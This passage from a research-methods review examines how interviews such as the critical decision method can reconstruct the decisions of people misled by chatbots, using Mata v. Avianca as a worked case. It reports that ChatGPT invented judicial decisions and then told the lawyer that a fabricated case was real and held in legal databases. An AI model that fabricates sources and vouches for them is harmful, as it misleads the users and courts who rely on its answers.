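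Equipment limits who can take part and how naturally they can work. Tang and colleagues' sessions lasted about two hours, with recalibration before every task, and participants had to avoid large head movements. Dissanayake and colleagues needed people who could use a laptop without prescription glasses. They also excluded two participants because recording or software failures left their sessions incomplete, and found the pulse signal from the smart glasses too noisy to use.

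Collecting more traces also means making more comparisons, which leads to more chance findings. A researcher can limit these by deciding in advance which question to use each trace to answer. In a study of a coding agent, the logs might show whether a developer ran a test that could expose the error, while a belief probe shows whether she thinks the code is correct. Gaze data would then be worth collecting mainly to answer a specific question that the other records can't, such as whether she looked at the test result before accepting the code.

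To limit the burden on each person, researchers could record logs and final beliefs for everyone and randomly choose smaller groups for eye tracking, thinking aloud or a replay interview.

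## Reconstructing a mistaken decision through cognitive task analysis

Eye trackers and microphones can record a mistake only if a researcher has set them up beforehand, and many serious mistakes happen during ordinary office work, when no researcher is present. In March 2023, two New York lawyers filed a document in federal court that relied on judicial decisions ChatGPT had invented. They did not tell the court where the decisions came from until late May. To find out how an error like this began and why it lasted, a researcher has to work backwards from documents and memories.

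The critical decision method, the best-established form of cognitive task analysis, does this through an interview about one real incident. The lawyers' case, Mata v. Avianca, produced enough sworn testimony to try the method using the written record, along with contradictions that show how such accounts can go wrong.

### One incident, several passes

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, largely by interviewing fire commanders. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as a variant of Flanagan's critical incident technique, with added questions about expertise, such as which cues mattered and what made a situation seem typical.

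*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) explains the stages in more detail. The interviewer first helps the person choose an incident, usually from the previous three months, in which experience made a difference. Incidents that include errors are also useful. The person then tells the whole story while the interviewer listens and asks only for clarification. Next, they build a timeline of what happened and what the person knew or could see at each point.

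The interviewer then goes back through the timeline with two sets of questions. The first is about how the person understood the situation and what changed that understanding. The second is about decision points, the moments when the person could have acted differently. These include moments when the person considered only one action but someone else might have chosen another. Hypothetical questions, such as what would have happened without a particular action, can bring out expectations the person had not mentioned. The interview can take up to two hours.

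The table shows some of the questions Klein and MacGregor asked wildland firefighting commanders, and how a researcher might adapt them for someone who has used a chatbot.

| Purpose | Question about a fire | Question about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What was the command objective? | What did you need from the chatbot at that point? |
| Information | What relevant information did the officer have, and how did he get it? | What was on the screen, and what else had you read? |
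| Confidence | How confident was he in the information? | How likely did you think it was that the answer was right? |
| Options | What other options did he consider? | Did you consider doing anything else before using the answer? |
| Experience | How might a less experienced officer have acted? | What might a specialist in this subject have noticed? |
| Missing help | What training or information could have improved the decision? | What would have made you stop and check? |

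*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) offers a shorter template with a set of questions about "guidance". Hoffman had studied weather forecasters, who use that word for the output of computer models, so the questions suit a chatbot with little change. One of them, "How did you know if you could trust it?", assumes that the person thought about trust at the time. It would be safer to ask first what she did with the chatbot's answer.

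Klein and MacGregor's theory of expert decisions explains why an interviewer may have to find the decision points herself. They argue that experienced commanders recognise a situation as typical, think of the usual response and carry it out unless they see a reason it would fail. Commanders seldom compare options. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer in this way may not remember deciding anything. Klein and MacGregor also found it particularly hard to learn which cues had prompted such quick recognition, because people were less conscious of them.

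They distinguish two ways in which new information can change a person's understanding. In an elaboration, the person keeps the same basic picture and adds detail. In a shift, the person abandons that picture and adopts new goals, as when a commander realises that his crew can't put out a fire and must evacuate the building. This distinction helps in studying misled users, who may notice every warning and still fit each one into their original picture.

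### How far the accounts can be trusted

*The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) summarises the main evidence on the method. In one study, people described their incidents in the same way three and five months after a first interview. In others, separate analysts coded the interviews with acceptable agreement. Interviews with nurses produced findings that an independent group of nurses judged accurate, useful and specific, and that included expertise missing from existing training materials.

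These results support using the interviews to collect expert knowledge more than they support claims about what one person thought on one occasion. Someone can repeat a false account consistently for five months, especially after telling it often, and analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong. The nurses could judge whether a sign of illness was real and worth teaching, but not whether a particular colleague had noticed it on a particular night.

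None of this evidence comes from users of language models, either. Researchers have mostly used the method in work such as firefighting, nursing and military command. Interviews in the recent chatbot studies, such as Visani Scozzi and colleagues' with academics, have been closer to short debriefings. An interviewer using Klein's method would instead ask the academics to choose an occasion when a chatbot had misled them in their own work, and would spend an hour or two going through it with them.

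Another difficulty is that Klein's interviewers usually studied skilled people who had handled a hard case well. Such people often enjoy explaining what they did, and Klein and MacGregor report that some who were not on the interview list volunteered. A lawyer embarrassed by a mistake she made using a chatbot is unlikely to be as willing to talk about it.

### A version for people without two hours

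The full method takes practice to learn and produces a lot of unstructured material. In the 1990s, the US Navy wanted a method that its course designers could use without a background in psychology. In response, *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) presents three shorter interviews, which researchers can use together or separately.

In the first, the task diagram, an expert divides a task into three to six steps and says which require difficult thinking. In the second, the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for brief examples of skills such as spotting anomalies, improvising or coping with faulty equipment. In the third, the simulation interview, the expert works through an invented incident and then explains its main events, including the cues and the mistakes a novice might make.

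The shorter version therefore replaces one real incident, explored at length, with several brief examples and a scenario that the researcher supplies. The interviewer no longer has to find a suitable incident and put its events in order, but loses some of the detail about how one decision led to the next.

Militello and colleagues tested the methods with graduate students who had never done this kind of analysis. The students interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians and used what they learned to write training materials. Only 11 students used the new methods, after a six-hour workshop, while the others prepared their own questions. Two researchers from the company that developed the methods, who did not know which students had used which approach, classified more than 90% of the items produced with the new methods as about thinking rather than facts or routine actions.

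But the materials from the two groups differed little. The test shows that beginners can collect useful information with these interviews, but not that they collect more than they would with questions of their own. Large differences between students in the same group may have hidden a benefit. The experts who assessed the materials didn't always agree. The two electronic warfare instructors agreed on the importance of only 34% of the suggested changes to a training manual, perhaps because they had served on different types of ship.

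Unlike the critical decision method, the simulation interview lets chatbot researchers plant the same error in every participant's scenario. It can also work on a larger scale. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through realistic simulated emergencies and were interviewed after each one. A similar study could give 100 lawyers a brief containing an invented case and ask those who missed it how they had understood each page, although they would not face real consequences such as losing a client.

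### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed to show that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit.

Steven Schwartz did the research and the writing. He had practised law in state courts for about 30 years but was not admitted to the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the documents. Their firm used Fastcase, a research service that gave Schwartz only limited access to federal decisions.

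According to the sanctions order that Judge P. Kevin Castel issued on 22 June 2023, Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The reply contained an argument but no cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT supplied them. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court. Schwartz looked for the full decision, failed to find it and cited it anyway.

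The table applies the critical decision method to what followed. It is reconstructed from the sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn statements, not from interviews. The second column gives what each lawyer said he believed, which was not always what the judge concluded.

| Decision point | What the lawyer said he believed | Cues that supported the belief | Warnings he missed or dismissed | What would have exposed the error |
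|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March: Schwartz asks ChatGPT for cases | ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine" | What he had heard about it; fluent answers on the right subject | The first answer contained no cases, and they appeared only when he asked for them | Looking up every citation before using any of them |
| Before 1 March: Schwartz cites *Varghese* | The case was real but hard to obtain | A case name, a court, a citation and plausible legal reasoning | He had searched for the full decision and not found it | Opening the cited volume, where that page belongs to a different case |
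| 1 March: LoDuca signs the document | Schwartz's research was reliable | More than 25 years of working together; a draft that read well | He had not seen any of the decisions | Reading one decision, or asking Schwartz how he had found it |
| 15 March: Avianca's lawyers reply that they can't find most of the cases | Schwartz thought the cases might be unpublished, under appeal or difficult to access | His belief that ChatGPT could not invent a case | Opposing lawyers had looked for the cases and failed | Asking the appeals court, or a law librarian, for *Varghese* |
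| 25 April: the lawyers give the court the text of the decisions | Schwartz still could not imagine that ChatGPT had made up several cases | Text that resembled court opinions | The judge had ordered them to produce copies, and they had only excerpts | Reading *Varghese* from beginning to end |

The last check would have needed no database. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by a passenger denied boarding on an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis gibberish.

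By Schwartz's account, his first false belief was that ChatGPT searched for cases, and he held it before he typed anything. What he had heard about the product may have caused this belief. The point of misunderstanding came slightly later, when ChatGPT produced descriptions of decisions and he took the decisions to be real. The descriptions also strengthened his earlier belief, because he would have expected a search engine to return case names and citations.

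If his account is true, he responded to each later warning by elaborating his existing explanation instead of shifting to a new one. When he couldn't find *Varghese*, he concluded that it was hard to find, and when Avianca's lawyers couldn't find it either, he concluded that it might be unpublished. The citation he had copied contradicted this, because it was to the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes federal appeals courts' decisions. A lawyer with more experience in federal courts would probably have noticed the conflict immediately.

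This suggests that a general warning might not have helped him much by March. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would have fitted his picture of it as a search engine that sometimes returns a poor result. He needed to know that it could write a decision that no court had issued. A rule that nobody in the firm may cite a decision without opening it in an official or commercial database would have been a more practical safeguard, because it works even if the lawyer misunderstands the chatbot.

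LoDuca's mistake was to trust a colleague rather than a chatbot. He testified that he had checked the document for flow and large grammatical errors, and he did not know how Schwartz had done the research. A study that observed only the person using the chatbot would have missed LoDuca's decision, although he was the last person who could have stopped the filing. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from a US health research agency, recommends interviewing the primary decision-maker in an incident. Here the researcher would need to interview both men separately.

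### Testimony with a penalty attached

Each lawyer had a strong legal reason to shape his account to show that he had sincerely believed the cases were real. Judge Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, so he applied a standard that required subjective bad faith, which depends on what a person knew or believed. He found bad faith and ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty.

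Some of what Schwartz and LoDuca told the judge was untrue. Schwartz first swore that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his legal research, then acknowledged at the hearing that it had supplied all of his cases. LoDuca had asked for more time in April, saying he was on vacation, but it was Schwartz who was away.

Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of a short exchange in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases contained it. In an affidavit filed on 25 May, Schwartz attached screenshots of the exchange and said that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In a declaration on 6 June, he said that he had asked only after the court made him suspicious, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was not telling the truth.

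Within two weeks, Schwartz gave opposite accounts of what the same words had led him to believe. The people in Militello's summary who repeated their stories consistently after five months faced no penalty for what they said. A time stamp on the chat could rule out one of Schwartz's accounts by showing when he asked his question, but it could not show what he believed when he read the reply.

Judge Castel also rejected part of the table's belief column. He concluded that by April, Schwartz knew of facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* did not exist, and had consciously avoided confirming it. If so, by the last row Schwartz suspected the truth and ChatGPT was no longer misleading him. He would then have needed a colleague or a rule to make him check whether the case existed, rather than the better information that would help a lawyer who didn't know it was invented.

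Some of the court papers are more reliable than others. Schwartz typed his requests for cases before he had any reason to defend himself, so the chat log is good evidence of what he wanted from ChatGPT. He later admitted that he had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, and LoDuca admitted that he had read none of the decisions. Both admissions were damaging, which makes them more believable than statements that helped the two lawyers. Schwartz's statements that he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases may well be true, but they are the ones he had the most reason to make.

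An interviewer could reduce the pressure by promising confidentiality and waiting until the litigation was over. When Schwartz admitted he had not found *Varghese*, Judge Castel pointed out that he had cited it anyway. That is a proper remark for a judge, but it prompts a justification. The interviewer would instead ask what Schwartz thought had happened to the case, what he did next and whether he considered leaving it out.

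### Hindsight

Every reader of the table knows that the cases were false, and so did the lawyers by the time they testified. This knowledge makes the warnings look more obvious than they may have been. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had been told how it ended rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he told them to answer as if they didn't know.

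Hindsight affects the table in two ways. Schwartz may have remembered more doubt than he felt, or exaggerated his innocence because the error now seemed so glaring. The person who builds the table is also more likely to include details that turned out to matter. For example, ChatGPT's first reply contained no cases, which looks like a warning now. But Schwartz had asked only for an argument, so at the time he may have thought he needed to ask a better question.

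Klein and MacGregor's timeline offers some protection because it records what a person could have known at each point. The interviewer should go through it in order and ask what the person expected next before discussing what happened. She should also ask about cues that supported the mistaken belief, which the third column of the table covers. Without those cues, a reader can see what Schwartz missed but not why the cases convinced him.

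A researcher can also test how obvious a warning was, which gives better evidence than the opinion of someone who already knows the answer. She could mix *Varghese* with real decisions and ask lawyers who have never heard of the case to summarise them all. If nine out of ten noticed that the facts changed halfway through, Schwartz's failure to notice would suggest that he had not read the case carefully. If only two did, the text was more convincing than Judge Castel's description implies.

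### Memory

Klein and MacGregor preferred recent incidents but found that people seemed to remember critical ones well even after a year or more. Those incidents were vivid, sometimes with lives at risk, and people had thought and talked about them since. Such good recall is plausible for a fire but less so for a lawyer reading a paragraph on a screen and copying a citation, because nothing about that moment seemed important until much later. Schwartz testified in June about research he had finished by 1 March, more than three months earlier.

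Talking about an incident can also change how people remember it. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" with "smashed into" for some students. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 32% of those who had read "smashed" said they had seen some, compared with 14% of those who had read "hit". By June, Schwartz had discussed his research with colleagues and lawyers and had read the judge's orders, and he could have mistaken details or explanations from them for his own memories.

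An interviewer should therefore let the person finish the story before naming any error. Asking Schwartz "When did you first realise that the cases were fake?" would suggest a single moment of realisation. Asking "What did you make of Avianca's reply?" instead would leave him free to say that he had doubted the cases, had barely read the reply or could not remember.

Saved chats help more than careful wording does because they preserve the exact prompts and replies, a record that fire commanders' interviewers never had. If the person describes a reply from memory before the researcher shows it to her, comparing her description with the actual reply gives some idea of how much else she may have forgotten. As with a gaze replay, though, what she says after seeing the reply may not come from memory.

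### The errors that nobody finds

The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca came to light because the other side looked them up and the judge demanded copies. Invented cases are comparatively easy to catch, since a search for the citation turns up nothing or the wrong case. When a chatbot misdescribes a real decision, the citation is valid, so someone has to read the decision to discover the mistake.

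Court papers can overrepresent the errors that are easiest to discover. Suppose 100 lawyers cite invented cases and another 100 cite real cases that a chatbot has misdescribed. If opponents and judges discover 80 of the first group's errors and 20 of the second's, invented cases will make up 80% of the public incidents but only half of the errors. A researcher who relied on court papers would conclude that lawyers mainly need to check whether cases exist, even though checking what the cases say is just as important.

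The selection also makes it hard to identify causes. Schwartz had limited access to federal cases, but a researcher can't tell from court records alone whether limited access makes such errors more likely or is simply common. Other lawyers with limited access may have used ChatGPT in the same month, looked up its citations elsewhere and deleted them, which would have left no court record.

Interviews can reach some of these people. Hoffman's template includes a knowledge audit question about times when the equipment indicated one thing and the person's own judgement another. A lawyer might answer by describing a false citation she caught the night before a deadline, which would supply the comparison that the court papers lack. Interviews would still miss errors that nobody has noticed, and the only way to find those is to check a random sample of finished work.

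### Stakes, expertise and weeks

Despite these weaknesses, an incident interview can examine decisions with real stakes, which the other methods seldom capture. The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment lost nothing if they accepted a wrong answer about gorillas. Schwartz risked his reputation and his client's case, and he still cited a decision he could not find. His case, however unusual, shows that high stakes alone do not guarantee that professionals will check.

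The interview can also draw on what an expert knows. It took Avianca's lawyers about two weeks to tell the court that they could not find most of the cases. An interviewer could ask them which citation they looked up first and what made them suspicious. Their answers might reveal signs that a lawyer new to aviation claims could learn, such as an important precedent that no other decision mentions. Klein's group interviewed paramedics in this way to list early signs of a heart attack for a training video.

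The most important advantage of reconstructing a decision may be that it can cover a longer period than a think-aloud session, which ends after an hour or so. Visani Scozzi and colleagues could not see whether the academics who put off checking an answer ever checked it. In Mata v. Avianca, Schwartz looked for one case before he filed, and Avianca's lawyers looked for many of the cited cases two weeks afterwards. Both checks produced the right result, but Schwartz explained it away. An experiment that ended when he pressed "search" would have missed his reaction and recorded him as a careful user.

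Law firms, hospitals and other employers could make such interviews more reliable by keeping their staff's chat histories and inviting staff to report false answers, including those they caught in time, without fear of punishment. An interviewer could then speak to the person involved within days, with the saved chat at hand and before a judge or an employer had asked anyone to explain what happened. The interviewer could also speak to a colleague who had rejected a similar false answer, and compare the two timelines at the point where they diverged.
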